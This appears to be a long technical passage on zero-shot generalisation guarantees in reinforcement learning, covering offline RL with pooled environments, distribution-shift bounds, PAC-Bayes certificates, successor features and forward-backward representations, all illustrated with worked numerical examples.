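In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded episodes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that pooling recordings from several environments can be a serious mistake. Without labels showing which environment each episode came from, the pooled data look exactly like data from a single average environment. In this average, each environment's weight for a given action depends on how often its recordings contain that action.

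Their example has two equally likely environments in which an episode is a single choice among three actions. The rewards below reproduce its averages.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Environment 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| True average | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The recorded agents knew their environments well. In environment 1 the agent nearly always chose A and occasionally B, and in environment 2 it always chose C. In the pooled data, A and C always earn 1 and B always earns 0. A standard offline learner will therefore choose A or C, even though each earns 0 on average across environments and B earns 0.5.

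Labels alone don't solve this, because nobody ever tried B in environment 2. Suppose instead that the recordings contain, for each environment, 10,000 uses of the favourite action and 100 of each other action. The pooled averages are 0.98 for A and C and 0.5 for B, so the pooled learner still makes the wrong choice. A learner that keeps the environments apart can estimate each action's reward in each environment, average the two estimates and correctly choose B.

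The first method, pessimistic empirical risk minimisation (PERM), estimates each candidate policy's value in each environment from that environment's own recordings and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. It then selects the policy with the highest average penalised estimate across environments. PERM subtracts a penalty where OMERM adds a bonus because an offline agent can't correct an overestimate by collecting more data.

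With n environments and a covering number N, the shortfall from the best policy on average is at most

7√[2 ln(6N/δ)/n] + 2 × (average uncertainty along the best policy's path).

The first term depends on how many environments the recordings come from. The second depends on how well the recordings from each environment cover the states the best policy would reach and the actions it would take. With only ten environments, the first term stays large even after a billion episodes, and the second stays large even with a thousand environments if nobody tried the right action in them.

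The constants are loose. With N = 1,000, 500 environments, and 95% confidence, the first term alone is 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, while the finite-class bound is 0.21. Reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 115,000 environments, compared with 2,100 under the finite-class formula.

The second method, pessimistic proximal policy optimisation (PPPO), goes through the environments one at a time, adjusts its policy slightly after each, and finally picks one of the resulting policies at random. The first term of its bound is 10√(H² ln A / n), which doesn't depend on the number of states. Such a bound can't hold for every family of environments. Suppose the button task has a million rooms, 10,000 training environments and enough recordings to make the uncertainty term negligible. An episode has two steps, one to enter the room and one to press a button, so the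 bound on the shortfall is 0.17. But the recordings cover at most 1% of the rooms, and PPPO presses buttons at random in the others, so its true shortfall is about 0.5. A bound of this form is possible if the best policy visits the same states equally often in every environment, for example because only the rewards differ.

In practice, behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate the recorded actions, can work better than offline reinforcement learning. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Mediratta and colleagues, compared the two. Wang, Yang and colleagues report that offline reinforcement learning generalised poorly to new environments and that cloning did better. Their explanation is that cloning converges to the recorded agent's policy instead of optimising for an average environment that doesn't exist. This makes sense if one policy produced all the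 recordings and works in every environment. The advantage doesn't follow from the three-action example, where cloning would choose A and C about half the time each and would also earn about 0.

### Predicted counts and Procgen

The best-known measurements of how performance depends on the number of training environments come from Procgen, a set of 16 video games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps each, then tested them on unseen levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 training levels for a standard test, which is close to the point where generalisation begins.

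By comparison, a network of 500,000 parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so the finite-class bound applies. The bound requires about 555 million levels to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 levels, it only guarantees a gap of at most about 24, which is vacuous because the gap can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing 0.1 with 10,000 levels would require a class small enough that fewer than 300 bits could identify any policy in it.

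The bound is so pessimistic because it covers every setting of the network's weights, including those that memorise each level separately. Training reaches only a small part of these settings, and the policies it finds in practice generalise much better than the worst ones. PAC-Bayes bounds are designed to use this, but they need a prior that already gives reasonable weight to the policies training will find.

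A separate experiment by Cobbe and colleagues supports part of the theory. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. The agents rarely got past the 20th level, so they saw very few environments no matter how long they trained. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, the agents showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

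In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels improved the score on the training levels themselves. A bound on the gap can't predict this, and the bounds on the shortfall assume that training finds the best policy for the sample, an assumption that should get harder to satisfy as the sample grows. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set of levels acts as a curriculum, with easier levels preparing the agent for harder ones. More environments can therefore help both by making the sample more representative and by making learning easier.

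In some of the games, the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both the training levels and the new ones. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, addresses this by comparing the agents' scores with random play on the same levels. After a relatively short training run of 8 million steps on 200 levels, the agents scored clearly above random play on new levels in five of the eight games tested. The study didn't vary the number of training levels, so it doesn't update the earlier curves.

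Agents trained on 200 levels of the game Heist averaged 2.88 on new levels, compared with 3.15 for random play. Extending the training to 25 million steps raised their score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but didn't improve their score on new levels.

Keshari also found that the result depends on how the agent chooses actions from its learned probabilities. In the game Miner, agents that sampled actions from these probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels. The same networks scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, below the 1.17 for random play. A PAC-Bayes certificate covers the randomised policy that the designer evaluated, so it no longer applies if someone makes the policy deterministic before deployment.

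## What if the test environments come from a different distribution?

Sampling guarantees assume that the training and test environments come from the same distribution, but in practice they often don't. Suppose a robot trains on floors whose friction is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, then works in a building where friction is uniform between 0.5 and 0.7. With enough training environments, the robot's average score is a good estimate of its mean value over the training floors. But its mean value over the new floors may be lower, so a guarantee for the new building needs an extra term to cover the difference.

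### A term for the overlap

Let v(c) be the policy's value in context c, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let P be the training distribution of contexts and Q the test distribution. By the same argument that the proof of the simulation lemma applied to episodes, the policy's mean values E_P[v] and E_Q[v] differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. So

mean test value ≥ mean value on the training sample − sampling term − TV(P, Q).

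In the friction example, the two ranges overlap only for floors with friction between 0.5 and 0.6. Half of each distribution lies outside that overlap, so the distance between them is 0.5. With 1,000 policies and 500 environments, the sampling term was 0.103. A policy that averages 0.9 in training is therefore guaranteed an average of only 0.9 − 0.103 − 0.5 = 0.297 in the new building. More training environments would reduce the sampling term but not the distance.

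The loss can be this large. For example, a policy that always succeeds at frictions up to 0.6 and always fails above that has a mean value of 1 in training and 0.5 in testing.

If the test range is 0.7 to 0.9, the ranges don't overlap at all. The distance is then 1 and the bound is vacuous.

### Why training data alone can't give a guarantee

No proof could establish the guarantee for that range without a further assumption. Suppose an episode is a single choice between braking gently and braking hard, and two families of tasks are identical at every friction up to 0.6. Above 0.6, gentle braking earns 1 and hard braking earns 0 in family A, and the rewards are reversed in family B.

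Training on floors with friction up to 0.6 produces the same data in both families, so any given training method will produce the same policy, or the same random mixture of policies, for both. If the deployed robot brakes gently with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in family A and p in family B, and one of these is at least 0.5. Adding a friction sensor or a million more training floors in the same range doesn't help. With ten options and ten families, each with a different correct option, the regret is at least 0.9 in at least one family.

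For the test range from 0.5 to 0.7, only half the floors are above 0.6, so the same argument gives a mean regret of at least 0.25.

Chapman and colleagues likewise say that zero-shot generalisation from a few contexts is impossible without enough structure and prior information. Some assumption must connect the test contexts to the training contexts. The simplest is that a policy's value changes gradually as the context changes.

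### A term for the distance

Suppose the policy's value changes by at most L per unit of context. Pair every training context c with a test context c′, in such a way that the first members of the pairs follow P and the second members follow Q. The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q), here between contexts instead of next states, is the average distance between c and c′ under the pairing that makes this average smallest. For any pairing,

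E_P[v] − E_Q[v] = E[v(c) − v(c′)] ≤ L × E|c − c′|,

and the best pairing gives L × W(P, Q).

In the friction example, the best pairing matches each training floor with a test floor whose friction is 0.1 higher, so the distance is 0.1. With L = 2, the term is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The table again uses a sampling term of 0.103 and a policy that averages 0.9 on the training sample.

| Test friction | Total variation term | Wasserstein term, L = 2 | Guaranteed mean value, using the smaller term |
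|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.797 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.597 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.6 | 0.197 |

The bound of 0.6 in the last row is also tight. If a policy's value falls linearly from 1 at a friction of 0.4 to 0 at 0.9, its mean is 0.8 in training and 0.2 in the test, a difference of 0.6.

The Wasserstein term is sometimes the larger one. Suppose L is 10, and the test floors are like the training floors except that 5% are covered in oil and have a friction of 0. The total variation distance is 0.05. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the Wasserstein term is 10 × 0.025 = 0.25.

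L is hard to determine. It can be derived from the simulation lemma, as in the version by Cho and colleagues, but the lemma's factor of H means that next-state distributions must change very little with friction. For 100-step episodes with a total reward between 0 and 1, guaranteeing L = 2 this way requires that they change by at most 0.02 per unit of friction, or 0.01 between frictions of 0.4 and 0.9. A designer could instead measure how quickly the score changes between 0.4 and 0.6, but in the braking example the score stays constant up to 0.6, so the measured L would be 0.

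Regret is harder to bound than loss. The shift term enters twice, as in the simulation lemma, and L must also hold for the best policy on the test distribution. For the range from 0.7 to 0.9, the two terms add up to 1.2, which makes the bound vacuous.

Some of this weakness is unavoidable even when L = 2 is correct. Suppose gentle and hard braking both earn a reward of 0.5 up to a friction of 0.6. Above that, the reward for one rises by 2 per unit of friction, and the reward for the other falls by 2. At a friction of 0.8, one earns 0.9 and the other earns 0.1, but nothing in the training data indicates which is better. Every training method therefore risks a regret of at least 0.4 at that friction.

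### Certificates that allow for a shift

The PAC-Bayes certificates described earlier, which bound a randomised policy's mean cost, can also include a term for a shift. Majumdar and colleagues assume a known limit, B, on an f-divergence between the test and training distributions. The f-divergences are a class of measures based on the ratio of the probabilities that two distributions assign to each environment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one of them, and for it their inequality is

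mean test cost ≤ B + E[exp(C − 1)],

where C is the cost of an attempt in the training distribution, between 0 and 1. Used directly, this is loose. Even with no shift and no failures, the right-hand side is exp(−1), or 0.37. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also infinite if the test includes environments that never occur in training, such as a floor with a friction of 0.65.

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, use the Wasserstein distance instead. Let ρ be the largest shift that the certificate should cover. With probability at least 1 − δ over n training samples, the mean cost under the worst test distribution within distance ρ is at most

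mean training cost + ρ × E[L(K)] + √[2 E[σ(K)²] (KL + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)].

Here K is a controller drawn from the posterior, and L and σ are averaged over the posterior. L(K) is the most the controller's cost can change per unit change in the sampled quantity. σ(K) measures how widely the controller's cost varies between samples. It replaces a fixed upper limit on the cost, so the theorem also covers unbounded costs. The proof adds the Wasserstein term for each controller to an existing PAC-Bayes bound.

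The shift term depends on the controller, so it can change which controller training favours. Suppose one controller has a training cost of 0.10 and L = 2, and another has a training cost of 0.14 and L = 1. With ρ = 0.08, the shift term raises their costs to 0.26 and 0.22, so training favours the second, less sensitive controller. Herceg and Antunes criticise the f-divergence approach because its penalty is the same for every controller.

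They calculate L(K) for linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and the control, plus a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. Each sample is the sequence of disturbances over a whole episode. With their measure of cost, L(K) is the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify such a sequence.

The designer needs to know ρ but not the test distribution, and the certificate can be false if the true shift is larger than ρ. The designer also needs the system's equations and either the covariance of the training disturbances or a limit on their size. The equations must stay the same at deployment. A change in friction would usually alter them, so these calculated certificates don't cover the robot on new floors. The general theorem could cover that case if someone supplied a valid L(K). Herceg and Antunes leave uncertainty about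 the equations to future work.

Their numerical test is a ten-step task with a two-number state, like the position and velocity of an object. Each sample contains 22 random numbers (including the starting state), each with a standard deviation of 0.02, and ρ is 0.08. A shift of size ρ could move each of the 22 numbers by 0.017, a little less than one standard deviation, and still produce a total variation distance of 0.95.

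They moved the mean of the disturbances by an amount within ρ. At every sample size they tried, the actual test cost exceeded the certificate without the shift term. The certificate with the shift term held, and training on it also produced a controller with a lower test cost. The experiment used one simulated system and a shift chosen to fit within ρ, so it doesn't show that anyone could choose ρ well for a real system.

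As before, more data reduces only the sampling term. Suppose KL is 50 and every controller has the same amplification factor. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 then reduces the sampling term in this example from 0.022 to 0.002 times that factor, while the shift term stays at 0.08 times the factor.

### Extrapolating from known equations

Chapman and colleagues train an agent in a single context and use derivatives to imitate nearby ones. A Lipschitz constant only limits how fast the dynamics and rewards change with the context, but this method also needs the direction of change. They assume that the dynamics and rewards have derivatives with respect to the context, and that these derivatives don't change too abruptly. They also assume that the context stays fixed during an episode, and that the agent observes both the context and, at every step, the derivatives. Observing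 the derivatives is realistic when engineers know a machine's equations of motion but not the exact values of its parameters.

For deterministic dynamics, let f(s, a, c) be the next state after action a in state s and context c. From data collected at the training context c₀, the method approximates

f(s, a, c) ≈ f(s, a, c₀) + (c − c₀) × ∂f/∂c,

with the derivative taken at c₀. It adjusts the reward in the same way, including the effect of the changed next state. The error comes from the curvature that a straight line misses, so it grows with the square of the distance.

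For example, a force of 1 accelerates a cart of mass m by 1/m. If the training mass is 1, the derivative of the acceleration there is −1, so the linear approximation is 2 − m.

| Mass | True acceleration | Approximation | Error | Error if the mass is treated as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.909 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| 1.2 | 0.833 | 0.8 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.333 | −1 | 1.333 | 0.667 |

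Near the training mass, the approximation is far better than ignoring the change in mass. At twice the training mass it is no better, and at three times the training mass it predicts that the cart accelerates in the opposite direction to the push.

The error bound in Chapman and colleagues' theorem on estimated values also grows quadratically. Suppose rewards are at most 1 in size, the first and second derivatives of the dynamics and rewards are at most 1, the policy's action changes by at most 1 per unit of state, and γ = 0.4. Their theorem for deterministic dynamics then limits the error to 15(c − c₀)², which is 0.15 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.6 at a distance of 0.2. The theorem's conditions fail at a distance of 0.25.

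Another theorem uses this to bound regret. Suppose the estimated values are off by at most δ for all sufficiently smooth policies, and some such policy is within ε of the best in the true tasks. If training finds an equally smooth policy within ε of the best in the approximate tasks, its regret in the true tasks is at most 2δ + 2ε. In the example, the largest possible regret is 3.3. With perfect training, the regret is at most 0.3 at a distance of 0.1 and at most 1.2 at a distance of 0.2.

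Chapman and colleagues first checked the quadratic growth in a small grid world where the agent may slip off a cliff and the context is the probability of slipping. They could calculate all the values exactly, and the error grew roughly with the square of the distance, even with γ = 0.9.

They then trained neural networks on simulated control tasks and compared their method with training only in the original context and with local domain randomisation. Local domain randomisation trains in real contexts near the original, so it had exact data that their method only approximated. Their method and local domain randomisation both used contexts at a distance of 0.1 from the original.

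The approximations worked about as well as the exact data in most tests. On a pendulum with varying gravity and target torque, both methods consistently beat training in the original context alone. With either method, a simulated cheetah trained to run at a speed of 2 did nearly as well at target speeds from 0 to 2, while the agent trained only in the original context got worse.

Further from the training context, the results were mixed. The agent trained only in the original context did best when the pendulum's mass exceeded about 1.6 (it was 1 in training) and when the cheetah's target speed exceeded 2.6. It also did better than both methods on a version of CartPole when gravity changed, though Chapman and colleagues note that these changes went far beyond the 0.1 used in training. The straight-line approximation can't fully explain these results, because domain randomisation used exact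 data and also did worse.

Derivatives also don't help if the dynamics jump at some context, because the derivative before the jump contains no information about the dynamics after it. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) studies families of environments with such jumps and evaluates agents separately on interpolation and extrapolation.

### When only the image changes

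A robot that sees through a camera may face a new background while its task and physics stay the same. If the image counts as the state, nearly every state is new and the total variation distance between the distributions of starting states is 1. But the robot's policy chooses actions from a representation, a list of numbers that a part of its network called the encoder computes from the image.

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, base their bound on the representation. Let ϱ be the most that the new background can change the representation of any image. If the policy's action changes by at most L_π per unit of representation, and the reward by at most L_r per unit of action, the reward on one step changes by at most L_r L_π ϱ. Adding up the discounted steps of an episode gives

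transfer loss ≤ L_r L_π ϱ (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ).

With L_r = 0.1, L_π = 2, ϱ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the limit is about 2 on a scale of 100. The full bound adds terms for small changes in the dynamics and starting state, and for the limited number of training episodes.

However, the proof compares the two sets of actions on the same sequence of states, whereas in deployment a different action leads to a different next state. Suppose a robot earns 1 − |x| per step at distance |x| from the middle of a path, and nothing beyond distance 1. A new background makes it steer 0.1 to the right on every step. The reward doesn't depend directly on the action, so L_r is 0 and the formula bounds the loss at 0. Yet after ten steps the robot is off the path and earns nothing.

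The same paper's lemma for changed dynamics can fix this. If the next state changes by at most L_t per unit change in action, the new background has the same effect as a change of up to L_t L_π ϱ in the dynamics. As in the earlier smoothness bounds, the deviation can then grow exponentially. At 10% growth per step, changes of one unit per step can add up to about 138,000 units after 100 steps. The lemma therefore guarantees a small loss only if ϱ is extremely small, or if ϱ is small and the policy and dynamics don't amplify errors.

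Lyu and colleagues conclude that reducing ϱ is the most important way to reduce the loss, but a small ϱ isn't sufficient for good performance. An encoder that turns every image into the same numbers has ϱ = 0, and its policy would be useless in both training and testing. ϱ also can't be compared between networks. If an encoder doubles all its outputs and the policy halves them, ϱ doubles but the robot behaves as before. The product L_π ϱ, which limits the change in action, avoids this problem.

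Their experiments compared up to six training methods on four simulated control tasks, replacing the plain background with videos or changing the colours. DrQ, which trains with simple image augmentation, usually generalised worst and usually had the largest changes in representation and action. Methods that generalised well, such as PIE-G, whose encoder was pre-trained on ordinary photographs, mostly had small changes in both.

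In a task where a simulated walker only has to stand, DrQ's representation changed less than those of the two stronger methods tested, but its actions changed more with altered colours and with the hardest videos. Its policy was more sensitive to changes in its representation. Lyu and colleagues had also measured this difference on a walking task, where the largest ratio of squared change in action to squared change in representation was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G. They suggest that the change in action may be the better measure for comparing methods.

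These measurements also kept the sequence of states fixed and changed only the images, so they show how differently the agent would act at each moment, but not how much those differences would change which states it reaches.

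## How much carries over when only the reward changes?

When only the reward changes, everything the agent learned about where its actions lead is still true, whereas a change in the dynamics makes some of it false. For example, a warehouse robot can use what it learned about moving around a floor to fetch different parcels there. The agent is also told the new reward at test time, either as a formula or through states labelled with their rewards. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that this leaves no uncertainty about the reward.

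The simulation lemma already covers small changes in reward. The methods below are meant for large ones.

### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) assume that the reward on each step is a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w. The features φ describe what happened on the step, such as picking up a red parcel, and are the same in every task. The weights w are how much each feature is worth, so a new task is a new set of weights.

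For a policy π, the successor features of action a in state s are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes a and then follows π:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …],

where φ_t is the list of features on step t. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the policy's value after that action is Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. An agent that has stored ψ can therefore calculate how well an old policy would do on a new reward without a single trial.

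The agent then combines its old policies by a rule called generalised policy improvement:

1. Train a policy on each source task and store its successor features.
2. When the new weights arrive, multiply the stored successor features by them. This gives the value of every action in the current state under every stored policy.
3. Take the action with the highest value under any of the policies.
4. Do the same in the next state, where a different policy may supply the highest value.

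Suppose a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a 3 × 3 grid. A red parcel is in the top-left corner and a blue one is in the bottom-right corner, each two moves away. The robot collects a parcel by entering its cell, and γ is 0.9. One source task gave a reward of 1 for the red parcel and nothing for the blue one, and the other did the reverse. Under each stored policy, the robot fetches the parcel rewarded in that policy's source task and then stands still. The new task gives a reward of 1 for red and 0.8 for blue.

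| First move | Policy followed afterwards | Successor features (red, blue) | Value on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Red | (0.9, 0) | 0.900 |
| Up | Blue | (0, 0.729) | 0.583 |
| Right | Red | (0.729, 0) | 0.729 |
| Right | Blue | (0, 0.9) | 0.720 |

The highest value is 0.9, so the robot moves up and collects the red parcel on its second move. The red policy is now worth 0 whatever the robot does, while the blue policy is worth 0.583, so the robot crosses the grid and collects the blue parcel on its sixth move. Its total is 0.9 + 0.9⁵ × 0.8 = 1.372, which is the best possible. The red policy alone would have earned 0.9 and the blue policy 0.72, because each collects only one parcel.

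### The bound and its proof

Barreto and colleagues prove that, from any state,

zero-shot regret ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε).

Here φ_max is the largest length of the feature vector, the distance is from the new task's weights to the nearest source task's weights, and ε is the largest error in the stored policies' estimated values on the new task. Each source policy must be optimal on its own task.

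The proof has three steps. The first shows that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, apart from estimation error. Taking the best-looking action once and then following the best stored policy can't be worse than following a stored policy from the start, and the same is true at every later time step. Errors of up to ε in the estimates reduce this guarantee by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

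The second step bounds the regret of only the policy from the nearest source. If the two tasks' rewards differ by at most δ per time step, then by the simulation lemma that policy's regret on the new task is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The third step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that δ is at most φ_max times the distance between the two tasks' weights.

With γ = 0.9, features of length at most 1, a distance of 0.1 and no estimation error, the regret is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 10, so the agent is guaranteed to come within 20% of that value of the optimum. With γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 20 and the largest possible value is 100, so the share is also 20%. The effect of estimation error, however, grows with γ even relative to the largest possible value. An error of 1% of that value adds 2 to the bound at γ = 0.9, but 200 at γ = 0.99,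 which makes the bound vacuous because regret cannot exceed 100.

### Better and worse than the nearest source

In the parcel example, the nearest source weights are (1, 0), which are 0.8 away from the target weights (1, 0.8). The bound therefore allows a regret of 16 in a task where the best possible score is 1.372, while the true regret is 0. The second step of the proof uses only the nearest policy, so the bound does not account for the benefit of combining policies.

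The bound also grows with differences in the weights that don't change the best policy. Doubling every weight, for example, doubles every score but leaves the best policy unchanged. The tasks with weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) therefore have the same best policy, but their weights are 0.5 apart, so with γ = 0.9 the bound allows a regret of 10.

Combining policies can't supply a behaviour that none of them contains. Suppose there is also a green parcel in the top-right corner, and the new task rewards only that one. Neither stored policy goes there from the start, so every value in the table becomes 0 and the robot may stand still forever, while the best policy would earn 0.729. Generalised policy improvement evaluates each possible next action as if a stored policy took over afterwards. So the robot would pick up a green parcel in the next cell, but it may ignore one that is two cells away.

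A designer can prevent this by training on enough source tasks. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 requires every possible set of weights to be within 0.05 of a source task's weights. For three weights between 0 and 1, this is the covering problem from earlier, which needs more than 1,910 source tasks.

Far fewer source tasks may be enough in practice. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach 4 target positions, and its performance on 8 other targets improved as it trained. The bound can't explain this improvement because it was vacuous for all of the tasks. The features were the negative distances to the twelve targets, and each task gave a weight of 1 to its own target's feature and 0 to the rest. Any two tasks were therefore √2 apart, whether their targets were neighbours or at opposite ends of the arm's reach.

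### Forward-backward representations

Successor features work only for rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, remove this restriction by predicting a policy's successor measure instead of its feature totals. The successor measure is the expected discounted number of times the policy will visit each state-action pair from a given start. For any reward function, the policy's value is the sum, over all pairs, of these expected discounted visits multiplied by the pair's reward.

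Storing a successor measure in full takes a lot of memory. With 1,000 states and 4 actions there are 4,000 state-action pairs, so the successor measure of a single policy has 16 million entries. A forward-backward representation compresses the successor measures of a family of policies into two functions, each of which returns a list of d numbers. The forward function F(s, a, z) describes where the agent will go after taking action a in state s, and the backward function B(s′, a′) describes how to reach the pair (s′, a′). The list z, also of d numbers, selects the policy π_z, which always takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. Training, which needs no rewards, adjusts F and B until F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) matches how often π_z visits (s′, a′), relative to how often that pair occurs in the training data.

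When someone states a reward r, the agent calculates

z_r = average of r(s, a) B(s, a) over the training data

and follows the policy that z_r selects. If F and B are exact, the value of any policy π_z for this reward is F(s, a, z) · z_r. For z = z_r, this is the same quantity that the policy maximises when it chooses its actions. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own true values, and by a standard result such a policy is optimal. Touati and Ollivier conclude that an exact representation gives a regret of 0 for every bounded reward, however different it is from anything the designer had in mind.

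With an imperfect representation, the regret is at most 3ε × (largest reward)/(1 − γ), where ε is the average error in the predicted visits. If rewards are at most 1, γ = 0.9 and the error is 1% of all visits, this limit is 3, and the largest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same percentage error, the limit is 300, which exceeds the largest possible return of 100.

### What a finite dimension loses

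An exact representation exists if d is at least the number of state-action pairs, which is 4,000 in the example. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that no smaller d can encode every policy's visits exactly. They also prove that with a smaller d, the error in the predicted best value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. For continuous states, no finite d is enough for an exact representation.

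Some loss is unavoidable because the agent compresses the reward. If d = 100, it reduces a reward with 4,000 separate values to 100 numbers, so z_r is 0 for many nonzero rewards. If r is one of these rewards, −r also gives z = 0, so the agent follows the same policy for both. The best policy for −r is the worst for r, so the two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst possible scores under r. The agent therefore loses at least half of that range on at least one of the two rewards.

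The agent does worse on rewards that depend on information the compression loses. Touati and Ollivier expect the compression to preserve long-range structure and blur local detail. In their four-room grid, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal. With d of about 100, their method could navigate the video game Ms. Pac-Man from screen images.

A small d can be enough when only some rewards matter. Take a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap around, with five actions (four moves and standing still). Covering every reward exactly takes 500 dimensions, but Touati and Ollivier give a 4-dimensional representation whose policies reach any single target cell by a shortest path. They can't show that training would find it. If the designer knows that rewards will depend only on a robot's position, B can also take just the position as input without weakening the guarantee.

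*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* argues that a designer who knows which rewards are likely should optimise the features for them, since there is no reason to expect forward-backward features to be the best. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the best features for three kinds of random task: reaching a goal, dense rewards and scattered sparse rewards. The same features are best for all three, assuming the agent stays close to a reference policy.

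### Three sources of error

Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, divide the regret of such methods into three parts. For successor features with generalised policy improvement, the bound becomes

zero-shot regret ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (inference error + reward error + approximation error).

- The inference error is φ_max times the distance to the nearest source weights. It arises because the agent chooses among a limited set of policies.
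- The reward error is the largest difference between the stated reward and its closest weighted sum of features.
- The approximation error is ε, the error in the learned values.

Di Ventura and colleagues leave the factor 2/(1 − γ) off the approximation error, but Barreto and colleagues' proof includes it. Estimates that are off by ε can make an agent prefer an action that is worse by 2ε, and the agent may repeat that mistake on every step.

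Once the reward is known, a designer can calculate the inference error directly from the stored weights, but the reward error is harder to calculate. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes the usual way to find the weights, a linear regression of the labelled rewards on the features. The regression gives the average error on the labelled states, but the bound depends on the largest error in any state. Suppose a maze has 104 cells, the features only distinguish blocks of four cells, and the reward is 1 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere. The best fit assigns 0.25 to each cell in that block. The mean squared error is 0.007, but the largest error is 0.75, which makes the bound vacuous. An agent that values the four cells equally may settle in the wrong one and earn nothing.

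The approximation error is the hardest to measure because it is the difference between the learned predictions and the true ones, which are unknown. Touati and Ollivier note that even the training loss isn't observable. Since the dynamics don't change, a designer with access to the training environment can run the stored policies and compare the states they visit with the predictions. This checks only the starting points tried, and it isn't possible for an agent that learned from recordings alone.

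### Which error dominates

Di Ventura and colleagues measured all three parts in a four-room maze with 104 cells and 4 actions, small enough that they could calculate every value exactly. They compared three methods as they increased the number of dimensions. One, universal successor features, replaces the set of stored policies with a single network that takes the weights as an input.

| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
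|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policies with generalised policy improvement | Rises with more dimensions and becomes the largest part | Falls to 0 | Small |
| Universal successor features | None | Falls to 0 | Larger, and rises with more dimensions |
| Forward-backward representation | Largest part, but falls with more dimensions | None | Larger, and rises with more dimensions |

For the forward-backward representation, the inference error comes from compression to d numbers. For the stored policies, the inference error rises because the same few sources must cover a higher-dimensional weight space. Total error was similar for all three methods, so each mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. These results come from a single small maze with smooth rewards centred on a goal, and the methods used simple models instead of large networks.

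Evidence suggests that in larger environments, approximation error matters most. A forward-backward representation is hard to train because F and the policies depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues tested this in an environment with only three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answer. After 100,000 training steps, the representation had not converged to it.

One-step FB is a simpler version that predicts future visits only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. Its predictions converged to within 10⁻⁷ in the three-state environment. Even exact predictions don't guarantee an optimal policy, so one-step FB gives up the main theoretical advantage of the original. Yet on a scale of up to 1,000, it averaged 645 on a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 246 for the original, and 378 on a simulated cheetah, compared with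 271. In these two cases, training worked better with a weaker objective it could reach than with a stronger one it couldn't. On a simulated walker, one-step FB scored slightly lower than the original, 379 compared with 400. On a task of moving a cube to a goal, both versions scored 3 or less, while another method scored 30.

Poor data adds to the approximation error. The guarantee for forward-backward representations assumes that the training data cover every state and action the agent could reach. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that this coverage and d determine the quality of the representations in practice. Jeen found that with small or uniform datasets, the agent overestimates the value of actions missing from the data. The less data it had, the higher the values it predicted, even though its actual scores were low. In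 one test, Jeen removed every leftward move from recordings of a maze. The standard agent then failed to reach either of two goals, while a version that lowers its estimates for unrecorded actions reached both. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also identifies extrapolation to unrecorded actions as a problem.

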